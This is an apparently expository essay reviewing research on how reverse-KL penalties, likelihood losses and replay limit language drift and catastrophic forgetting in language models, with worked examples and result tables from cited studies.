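Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, trained two programs from scratch. One sent a message about a photograph, and the other used the message to pick that photograph out of 128. To bring the programs' invented language closer to English, they proposed penalising the reverse KL from the messages for each picture to a language model trained only on text. They warned that the word "red" might still not refer to the colour, and suggested also training the sender on human captions.

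This penalty compares the messages for one picture at a time with the text-only model, so it isn't zero in the card example, but it has the same blind spot. Let p be the text-only model and π̄ the speaker's overall distribution of messages. The average penalty splits into two parts:

E_x[KL(π(·|x)‖p)] = I(x; y) + KL(π̄‖p)

I(x; y) is the mutual information, which measures how much a message reveals about the scene. For the cards, the first part is 0.49 nats and the second is zero, before and after the swap. The penalty would fall to zero if the speaker ignored the card and chose a word at random. It therefore gives the speaker no reason to keep the original meanings and a small reason to stop communicating. The forward version has the same faults, and its value is 0.83 nats before and after the swap.

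### Better grammar, missing content

Lee and colleagues observed the effect of a text-only anchor on real sentences in a game where one program translated French image captions into English and a second translated the English into German. Both programs had first learned from translated talks. The first program's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German caption, so the English only had to be useful to the second program.

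The researchers scored translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Reward training raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 but cut the English score from 27.2 to 12.4. One model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions that mentioned a child, although nothing in its training data linked the two words.

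Lee and colleagues then added to the reward the log-probability of the English message under a text-only language model, which is the likelihood half of a reverse KL penalty. They also gave the program an entropy bonus. The English score recovered to between 21.6 and 25.1, with the best results from language models trained on image captions, but much of the recovery seems to have come from grammar. The table shows how often the program used a word of each kind when the human translation contained it. In the last row, the program also earned a reward for messages that helped an image-retrieval model find the right picture.

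| Training | "to" | Articles and similar | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 22% | 57% | 38% | 17% | 32% |
| With language-model reward | 55% | 72% | 39% | 18% | 21% |
| With language-model and picture rewards | 62% | 74% | 43% | 26% | 33% |

The language-model reward restored many function words but hardly changed the nouns and verbs, and the adjectives got worse. In one caption, a man's black jacket became just a jacket in both English and German.

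The language-model reward also narrowed the vocabulary. On the development captions, the policy used 3,197 distinct tokens with the task reward alone and 2,438 with the language-model reward added, compared with 3,046 in the human translations. With the added reward, it overused the most frequent tokens, including quotation marks, which are common in general text but rare in captions. This fits the earlier point that a likelihood term pulls the policy towards the most probable text unless the entropy bonus is strong enough.

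The picture reward helped with meaning because it depended on the scene, but rewarding the right content doesn't necessarily preserve grammar. Without the language-model reward, the picture reward raised the English score only from 12.4 to 14.2.

### The closest comparison of the two anchors

Lazaridou and colleagues tested both kinds of anchor, a KL term and continued training on human captions, using the same picture game and captions. They then collected 400 choices by human listeners for each speaker. Each choice was between two similar scenes, so guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the average log-probability of the messages under a captioning model that conditions on the picture.

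| Speaker | Trained partner correct | Human correct | Log-probability given the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original captioner | 77% | 78% | −7.7 |
| Reward, no anchor | 82% | 62% | −279.6 |
| Reward with KL term | 79% | 69% | −10.8 |
| Reward with caption likelihood, weight 1 | 90% | 69% | −10.6 |
| Reward with caption likelihood, weight 0.1 | 94% | 71% | −19.7 |

People understood the anchored speakers about equally well. With 400 choices, each human score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the gap between 69% and 71% could easily be due to chance.

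This is the closest to a direct comparison of how the two anchors affect meaning on the same data, but it has confounds. The paper doesn't state the direction of its KL term, though it is probably reverse KL, because the paper cites Havrylov and Titov, whose formula is a reverse KL. The anchors also differed in strength. The KL speaker's success with its own partner rose only from 77% to 79%, while the speaker with the stronger likelihood loss reached 90%. Most of the latter's gain was useful only to its partner. The gap between partner and human success, which Lazaridou and colleagues treat as a sign of pragmatic drift, was 21 points with the likelihood loss and 10 with the KL term. The KL speaker's gap may be smaller only because that speaker had changed less.

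They also retrained some speakers with a fixed listener trained on human captions. People then understood 75% of messages from the KL speaker and 68% from the likelihood speaker. This favours the KL term, but the likelihood speaker had the weaker weight of 0.1, and they did no run with a weight of 1.

Neither anchor made the speaker more useful to people than the captioner it started from, but a different method did. It froze the captioner, drew 20 captions from it and used the reward only to learn which one to send. With the best version, people chose correctly 86% of the time when the listener trained alongside the speaker and 87% when the listener stayed fixed. This method also limits drift without a penalty, because choosing among 20 samples can make a caption at most 20 times as likely as it was under the captioner's sampling distribution. The reverse KL from that distribution therefore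 can't exceed ln 20, or 3.0 nats, for any scene.

Even this wouldn't rule out private meanings. In another test, the speaker could send only human-written captions of the target picture. When training also changed how both programs processed images, the partner's accuracy rose from 88% to 96%, while human accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. As with "Mike has a hat", the problem was what the two programs had learned to infer from ordinary English.

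### How far paired data reaches

The card example suggests pairing each text with the thing it describes, as in a captioned picture or a translated sentence. A likelihood loss on such pairs penalises swapped words directly, but the pairs may cover only some of the words the speaker needs.

Lowe and colleagues trained two populations of 50 pairs of programs, one starting with 1,000 captioned images and the other with 10,000, and distilled each population into a single listener. Both listeners could understand new members of their own population, but the one from the 10,000-caption population understood human captions much better. Success within a group of programs is therefore weak evidence that their words have kept their human meanings.

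In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu and colleagues studied drift in a small artificial language that made it easy to see. Objects had five properties with five possible values each, and every value had its own word. The programs learned the language from only ten labelled objects and then trained on reward. For one value, the correct word gradually became less likely until a neighbouring word replaced it. Continuing to train on the labelled objects helped, but the receiving program still reconstructed some properties correctly from the wrong words. The researchers suspect the programs had overfitted to the ten examples.

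### Seeded iterated learning

Their alternative, seeded iterated learning, repeatedly trains a model on text from a slightly drifted copy of itself. In the French–English–German game, the copy (the teacher) first trains on reward for several thousand steps. It then translates the game's French sentences into English, and the original model (the student) trains on those translations for a few hundred steps. The German translator adapts to the student's English, and the next teacher starts as a copy of the student.

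Each round of imitation uses a likelihood loss, so it approximates a forward KL from the teacher to the student. But the teacher has already drifted, and the method uses no human text after pretraining. It relies on keeping the imitation short, in the hope that the student will learn the regular parts of the teacher's language and miss its quirks. After most rounds, the student's English was more probable than the teacher's under a separate language model. When the researchers stopped the cycle and continued with ordinary reward training, the English score fell sharply.

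They compared this method with a likelihood loss on French–English pairs, weighted by α. To measure meaning, they tested whether an image-retrieval model could use the English to find the right picture among 20, where random guessing would succeed 5% of the time. They measured form by the average loss of a separate language model on the English, where lower is better.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Language-model loss | Right picture |
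|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Reward, no anchor | 27.1 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Likelihood loss, α = 0.1 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Likelihood loss, α = 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Likelihood loss, α = 5 | 24.6 | 30.8 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

With its weight α set to 1, the likelihood loss did slightly better on meaning, while seeded iterated learning did better on form and on the task. At α = 0.1, the likelihood loss failed to prevent drift in either form or meaning. Human judges didn't confirm its small advantage on meaning. When they could see the French, they preferred seeded iterated learning in 63% of comparisons, though the test was so small that this difference could easily be due to chance.

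Neither the likelihood loss nor seeded iterated learning could supply meanings that the pretrained model lacked. The pretrained model had already failed on the caption "a man cooking burgers on a black grill". The model trained with the likelihood loss wrote "a man doing the kind on a black barbecue", and seeded iterated learning also produced nonsense in place of the cooking.

The same paper also tested a reverse KL penalty, which did worse than no anchor on both the German and the English. This is limited evidence against reverse KL, because the comparison changed the conditioning as well as the direction. The penalty's reference was a text-only model of English captions, while the likelihood loss used French–English pairs. The French–English translator from before reward training would have been a fairer reference. Lu and colleagues blame the penalty's entropy term, and removing it made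 the results better than with no anchor. Their explanation is consistent with the earlier formula, since a more random translation carries less information about the French.

In a second paper, Lu and colleagues also measured the trained translator's loss on human translations, which equals the forward KL from human translations to the policy plus a constant. Seeded iterated learning did considerably worse on this measure than the likelihood loss. Its own sentences looked fluent, but it assigned less probability to the sentences people had written. It did avoid the late collapse described earlier, which occurred with the likelihood loss after about 150,000 steps. The first paper reported each run at its best German score, so its table doesn't show how the likelihood-loss run ended.

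The second paper combines the two methods by adding the likelihood loss while the teacher trains on reward. The student still learns only from the teacher's text. The combination avoided the collapse and reached the highest final English BLEU, and its loss on human translations fell between those of the two separate methods. Mixing human sentences into the student's training data was less reliable, and the results depended heavily on the proportions. At least in this game, when and how training uses human text seems to matter, as well as the amount.

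### Drift as forward KL from human language

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study drift in reasoning models. They define it as

LD(π) = E_x[KL(P_HL(·|x)‖π(·|x))]

P_HL is the distribution of human language, and each text consists of written reasoning followed by an answer. The definition conditions on the prompt, so it would detect the swapped colour words.

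Like any forward KL, drift penalises a model much more for losing variety than for inventing text. A model that wrote gibberish 10% of the time and otherwise matched people exactly would have a drift of only 0.105 nats, so a low value doesn't guarantee that people can read the text. Readable text can also have a high drift.

Sullivan and Koller first prove that RLVR puts no upper limit on drift when the reward depends only on the answer. Their proof mixes the starting model with a second model that always writes the least human-like reasoning and then gives the best answer. As the second model's share grows, the expected reward never falls, but the probability of ordinary human reasoning approaches zero, so forward KL grows without limit. The proof shows that RLVR allows such drift but does not measure how often it happens.

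Their second theorem gives a finite limit for supervised training, provided that each checkpoint fits the dataset's distribution D at least as well as the starting model did. The proof begins with

KL(P_HL‖π) = KL(P_HL‖D) + E_HL[log(D/π)]

where the last average is over human texts. The first term doesn't change during training. The second has a limit that depends on KL(D‖π), which can't rise above its starting value, and on the largest ratio of human to dataset probability for any text. That ratio can be astronomical. If each token in a 200-token text is twice as likely in human language as in the dataset, the ratio for the whole text is about 10⁶⁰. The limit is finite, but it may offer little practical protection. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular supervised run could drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

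These theorems compare pure supervised training with pure reward training, so they don't show which anchor works better, but a similar argument applies to anchors. Suppose training never lowers the reward minus β times the forward KL from human language, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Drift can then exceed its starting value by at most 1/β, or 10 nats when β is 0.1. A reverse KL penalty would similarly limit the reverse KL but could leave this measure of drift unlimited, because a policy can almost stop using half of all human phrasings with a reverse KL of about 0.69 nats. Forward KL does better here largely because drift is itself defined as a forward KL.

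### Does limiting drift limit reward?

The third theorem is that any cap on drift caps the expected reward. For every cap, some looser cap allows a higher reward. The policy with the highest reward gives the best answer every time, so it assigns zero probability to human texts that end in other answers, which makes its forward KL from human language infinite. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning to keep improving models with RLVR.

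I don't think the theorem supports such a strong conclusion. It concerns the maximum possible reward, and a policy can approach that maximum just by becoming more certain of its answers. Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time, whatever reasoning they write. A model could copy their reasoning exactly and change only how often it gives the right answer:

| Model's accuracy | Drift |
|---|---|
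| 90% | 0 nats |
| 99% | 0.14 nats |
| 99.9% | 0.37 nats |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 nats |

Drift would approach infinity only as accuracy approached 100%, and no word in the reasoning would need to change its use.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection. They argue that if a model kept typical human reasoning on a problem people usually get wrong, but gave right answers, it would be attaching correct conclusions to wrong reasoning, and the reasoning would no longer mean what it used to. But the model could favour the rare human solutions that are correct. If people succeed 1% of the time, raising accuracy to 99% in this way gives a drift of 4.5 nats, and the model still writes only what some people would write. Their argument is stronger for problems that nobody can solve, because a right answer in human text would usually be a lucky guess.

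The theorem also depends on the direction of KL. A policy that samples from human language but keeps only the texts that end in the best answer earns the maximum reward. Its reverse KL from human language is minus the logarithm of the human success rate, which is 0.105 nats for a success rate of 90% and 4.6 nats for 1%. A cap on reverse KL above this value does not lower the maximum reward a policy can earn.

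### How readable is the reasoning?

Sullivan and Koller also trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with worked solutions. They used either supervised training on the solutions or DAPO, which normally has no KL penalty, with five random seeds per combination. To measure how easy the reasoning was to follow, they cut each solution off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models then guessed its final answer without seeing the question.

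The table gives the area under the resulting curve for RLVR minus the area for supervised training, so a negative number means the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow. In the last row, the readers were models trained with the same method but different seeds.

| Comparison | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Checkpoints with similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
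| Best checkpoints, read by other seeds | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

The differences for Llama and Gemma remained when accuracy was similar, so weaker maths alone doesn't explain them. Sullivan and Koller attribute the contrast with Qwen to how new the task was to each model. Before training, Qwen often solved a problem and then lost credit by carrying on with another one, so about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma rarely solved the problems at first and had to learn more. The last row suggests that separate Llama and Gemma runs also drifted in different directions, which would make it harder for one model to monitor another's reasoning.

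This is reasonable evidence that reward training without an anchor can make reasoning harder to follow, but only indirect evidence about meaning. The supervised models learned to imitate the worked solutions, so they had an obvious advantage in writing conventional ones. The readers were small language models, and people might have ranked the solutions differently. The experiments used only one dataset and three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so the evidence for a link to unfamiliar tasks comes largely from the difference between Qwen and the other two models. The experiments didn't test whether limiting drift lowers the reward.

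One example does look like a change in meaning. A question gives the price of grooming a dog as $100, and the RLVR-trained Llama model calls this "the total cost of the dog". The model still applies the discount correctly and gets the right answer, so the reward doesn't penalise the mistake. One sentence isn't enough to tell whether the phrase had a stable new meaning or the model had made an error. Lee and colleagues had better evidence with "punk", because they could count how often it replaced "child".

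Researchers could run the missing comparison of anchors on GSM8K, where every problem comes with a worked solution. They could fine-tune a reference model on those solutions and then train two copies of it on the same reward, one with a reverse KL penalty to the reference and one with a likelihood loss on the solutions. They would need to try several strengths of each anchor and compare runs with similar accuracy. They could then ask people what specific phrases in the reasoning referred to, which would test meaning more directly than asking a model to guess the answer.

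## Which anchor better protects earlier abilities

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at older ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In experiments, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which minimises a forward KL, usually causes much more forgetting than reinforcement learning with the standard reverse KL penalty. This is the opposite of what the mass-covering picture suggests.

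### Forward KL to new data and to old data

Fine-tuning on likelihood minimizes a forward KL but can still erase earlier abilities, largely because forward KL only pushes the model to cover texts in its target distribution. Suppose a model writes English half the time and French the other half, and developers fine-tune it on English contracts. If we consider only the choice of language, the likelihood loss is −ln e, where e is the probability of English. The loss is lowest when the model never writes French, because the target contains no French.

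If the developers also add a likelihood loss of equal weight on the model's old mixture of texts, the total loss is lowest when the model still writes French 25% of the time. Both terms are forward KLs, but only the added one is an anchor, because it holds the policy near its past behaviour instead of pulling it towards a new task.

Real models receive different prompts for different tasks, so a model can in principle learn to write contracts without forgetting French. Forgetting happens because the tasks share weights, and its extent depends on how training changes those weights.

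### How much SFT and RL forget

In *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each run used one task: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or solving arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). The SFT models imitated correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the RL models used GRPO. They then tested each model on the other tasks, maths problems and two safety tests. The table gives the results for the two larger models in percentage points, with a negative loss indicating an improvement.

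| Model and training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain on task | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

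Models trained with SFT learned more in three of the six cases but forgot more in all six. After SFT on the puzzles, the larger Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 in a chat test fell from 41.6% to zero. A drop this large may partly reflect a new habit, such as treating every request as a puzzle, as well as lost knowledge.

To explain the pattern, Chen and colleagues returned to bell curves. Their target had an old peak with 75% of the probability and a new peak with 25%. They trained a policy until its coverage of the new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured how much coverage of the old peak it had lost. A policy with a single bell curve lost 0.64 with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL, consistent with the mass-covering picture. A policy with two bell curves lost 0.12 with forward KL and almost nothing with reverse KL. The researchers consider the two-curve policy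 closer to a language model, which already has many modes.

The comparison is less even than it looks because the forward KL runs sampled only from the new peak, so they had no old data. The main text describes both directions as aimed at the new peak, but reverse KL to that peak alone would have pulled the old curve towards it. The reverse KL target must therefore have included the old peak. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same condition explicitly in its theory, where reverse KL barely disturbs a correct old mode when the target contains it. Forward KL to the two-peaked target would also have had its minimum where both peaks are intact.

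The two-curve policy also started with a second curve of the right weight, only 3 units from the new peak. When Chen and colleagues increased the distance to 4 to 6 units, training with reverse KL began to cause forgetting too.

### Is the KL penalty responsible?

Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs included a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Removing it made little difference to forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on instructions, so the penalty doesn't explain why most of these models forgot so little. If their code used GRPO's usual k3 loss, the penalty followed a forward KL gradient on the policy's own text.

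Chen and colleagues instead credit on-policy data, meaning text that the current policy has just written. In one test, they fine-tuned a model for two passes on correct answers it had written before training, and it still forgot a lot. When it wrote fresh answers at the start of each pass, it forgot little or nothing. Developers may therefore get much of RL's protection without sampling new text at every step.

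In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reached a similar conclusion from RL runs with no KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a larger model on a simulated robot task. At the same performance on the new task, RL kept more of the old abilities than SFT did. On the chemistry questions, they also tested separately the effects of sampling from the current policy and lowering the probability of wrong answers. A method that trained only on the policy's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that lowered the probability of wrong answers but used text from other models behaved like SFT.

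The three-message example from earlier sections shows why training on a policy's own samples keeps it close to its starting point. The reference model sends A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and only A and B are correct. If a teacher always writes B, SFT on the teacher's text trains the policy to send only B, which puts it 2.3 nats from the reference model in reverse KL. RL mostly samples A, so it mostly strengthens A. In the model with one adjustable score per message, small gradient steps on the reward alone reach 99% accuracy at a reverse KL of about 0.38 nats. The minimum at that accuracy is 0.31 nats.

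Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a 1-or-0 reward reaches the smallest possible value under ideal conditions, including that every step fits the policy exactly to its own correct answers and that the model meets a restriction neural networks generally don't satisfy. Small gradient steps don't fit the policy exactly, and they can reduce variety. In the example, they raise the odds of A over B from 6 to about 33 by the time C falls to 1%. A model trained with RL can therefore stay near its starting point and keep its other abilities while losing alternative answers to the task it is learning.

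### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on the KL between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task's inputs. To test this, they took a small network that could label both digits and clothing and trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. They then measured how much worse the network became at labeling clothing.

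Across many runs, forward KL from the starting model predicted forgetting best, with a fitted curve accounting for 96% of the variation (R² = 0.96). Reverse KL reached 0.93, and measures of weight change reached at most 0.58. For language models, the R² of forward KL was only 0.71. These KLs were measured on finished models, not used as terms in a training loss, so the 0.03 gap between them is weak evidence about which direction makes the better anchor.

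In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues also drew SFT labels from the always-correct distribution nearest the starting model in reverse KL, and SFT then forgot less than RL did. For example, suppose the starting model sees a 4 and gives each of the five even digits 18% and the odd digits 10% between them. The nearest distribution that is always right rescales the even digits to 20% each, at a reverse KL of 0.105 nats. One of the ordinary SFT datasets labelled every even number 0, which is 1.71 nats away.

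The ideal dataset follows the starting model's distribution restricted to accepted answers. This distribution is also the optimum under a reverse KL penalty as β approaches zero, but SFT learned it by minimising a forward KL. The target's distance from the starting model mattered more than the direction of the KL used to reach it.

The two studies conflict on one point. A model's own correct answers, written before training, are samples from this ideal distribution, so SFT on them should cause very little forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after such training on MMLU, compared with 0.3 after GRPO. Its forward KL from the starting model was 39.3 after SFT and 4.1 after GRPO, so SFT had moved it much further from the starting model even though it learned from its own text. One likely reason is that five sampled answers per question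 represent a distribution over long texts very poorly. Repeated training on them makes those exact texts much more probable. The digit task hardly has this problem because each image has only ten possible labels.

Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. With GRPO, the small Llama model reached a KL of 70.6 on the puzzles with no loss elsewhere, while a small Qwen model lost 14 points with a KL of only 3.0 on MMLU. Comparisons between tasks are rough because KL over whole answers tends to grow with their length, but a low KL on the new task clearly doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its earlier abilities.

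### Pretraining text against a stronger penalty

Neither study tested a likelihood loss on old data. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) came closest to comparing the two anchors directly. Training GPT-3 on human preferences had made it worse at several standard language tests, a decline known as the alignment tax. To reduce it, they tried a stronger reverse KL penalty and PPO-ptx, which mixes in pretraining text.

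"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" compared a KL penalty with added pretraining text on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Without pretraining text, raising the penalty's weight β as high as 2.0, 100 times its usual value, never fully restored the model's scores on two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP, and sharply reduced its reward. Results were similar whether the penalty's reference was GPT-3 or the fine-tuned model from which reward training began. With pretraining text, scores on both tests recovered once the text's weight γ reached about 20, with little loss of reward. The final models used a γ of 27.8 and a β of 0.02. They trained on eight pretraining examples for every answer they wrote, which doubled the training time.

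The next table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. Except in the last row, the prompts included worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Reward and KL penalty | Pretraining text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing an ending | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| DROP, no worked examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

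Pretraining text reversed most of the damage in the first four rows but little of it in the last. A separate model with only supervised fine-tuning scored 15.8 on that last test, so much of the loss probably arose before reward training. The protection also weakened when the researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, and its scores on both reading tests fell slightly below GPT-3's.

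The likelihood loss also preserved some errors. On a test of common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 19% of the time. Reward training with the KL penalty raised this to 52%, but only to 29% when pretraining text was added. For the largest models, the corresponding figures were 25%, 75% and 69%. Web text contains many of the misconceptions covered by the test, so anchoring a model to web text might preserve them.

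This result is strong evidence that training on pretraining text protects earlier abilities better than a heavier penalty does, but it doesn't isolate the effect of KL direction. The penalty applied only to customers' prompts, more than half of which asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while the likelihood loss covered a broad sample of internet text. A fair test of direction would need a forward KL penalty on the customers' prompts or a reverse KL penalty on the pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues, who also credit the pretraining data, ran neither. The penalty was still useful alongside the pretraining text, since human ratings of PPO-ptx were poor with β at either 0 or 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

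### Later comparisons of replay with KL penalties

Later studies disagree about how well replay (training on old data alongside a new task) works. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave a 3-billion-parameter model up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data. Averaging the model's weights from before and after reward training is simpler, and it still did better than replay on two of three benchmarks. Averaging also did better than KL penalties. Lin and colleagues suspect that the replayed text, about 0.01% of the pretraining data, was too small a sample of what the model knew.

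In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) compared the two anchors without any reward. They fine-tuned four Qwen models on small datasets for tasks such as writing headlines. Their penalty was a reverse KL on the new task's inputs. They replayed one piece of public web text per training example, because Qwen's training data isn't public. The table averages over the four models. Forgetting is the drop in performance on six general benchmarks, and learning is the gain in similarity to the reference answers on the new task.

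| Training | Forgetting (points) | Learning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Replay | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Replay and reverse KL, β = 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Replay and reverse KL, β = 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

A strong enough penalty nearly eliminated forgetting here, though it had not for GPT-3. It also slowed learning, and at β = 0.1 the models learned very little. Replay alone preserved learning but left a third of the forgetting, and tripling the web text reduced forgetting only to 4.6 points. Replay with a weak penalty did better than replay alone in both columns. The anchors seem to complement each other, as one would expect if they cover different prompts.

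Web text is a questionable substitute for a chat model's training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Forgetting in Language Models* why the choice of loss matters when it is used this way. Suppose an old text continues with "colour", but the reference model gives "color" 90% and "colour" 10%. A likelihood loss pushes the policy towards "colour", which teaches it the habits of the text. A forward KL from the reference model, calculated at the same point, preserves the model's own habits by keeping the policy at 90% and 10%.

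One study fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while replaying another developer's pretraining data. Using forward KL on the replayed text almost eliminated forgetting on tests of science and general knowledge, but using a likelihood loss on the same text caused more forgetting than no replay. Riemer and colleagues had found that likelihood training on substitute text helped, so it isn't always harmful, but forward KL looks safer when the original data is unavailable.

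Developers can also have the reference model write the old text. Marek and colleagues gave the Llama model only the marker that opens a document, and it produced articles, stories and code. With the forward KL loss, this text protected the model as well as the substitute data did. Riemer and colleagues had earlier found generated text too repetitive to help much. The results may differ because of how the models were prompted.

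No anchor can preserve every earlier ability if the network has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens of mostly English text per parameter, and then taught it Spanish. The model learned too little Spanish under strong regularisation and lost English under weak regularisation. A model of the same size with much less pretraining could learn Spanish without getting worse at English.

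These later experiments used supervised training, so their results may not apply to RL, which causes less forgetting. Within RLVR, the best evidence for replay is still DPH-RL's maths scores after database training, although that comparison changed more than the direction of KL. Phan and colleagues set up another comparison in RLVR, but their KL baseline also trains on general data, so it tests the effect of adding a penalty to mixed-data training rather than the difference between the two anchors.

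Low forgetting is also an incomplete measure of success, because a model can keep its earlier abilities simply by learning nothing new. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) therefore compares replay, regularisation and other remedies by how closely a model trained on RLVR tasks in sequence matches the performance of one trained on all of them together.

Replay and reverse KL can share a single loss. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* describes drawing some samples from old text and reweighting them so that the average gradient still matches that of reverse KL. If a tenth of the samples are old, no sample needs a weight above 1.11, which keeps rare samples from causing huge updates. Old answers then appear in every batch of reasonable size, even if the policy has almost stopped producing them.

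The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super, an open model whose post-training data is public. They mixed some of that data with new text generated by the unmodified model, and chose prompts for the abilities they most wanted to keep, such as chat, following instructions and reasoning.
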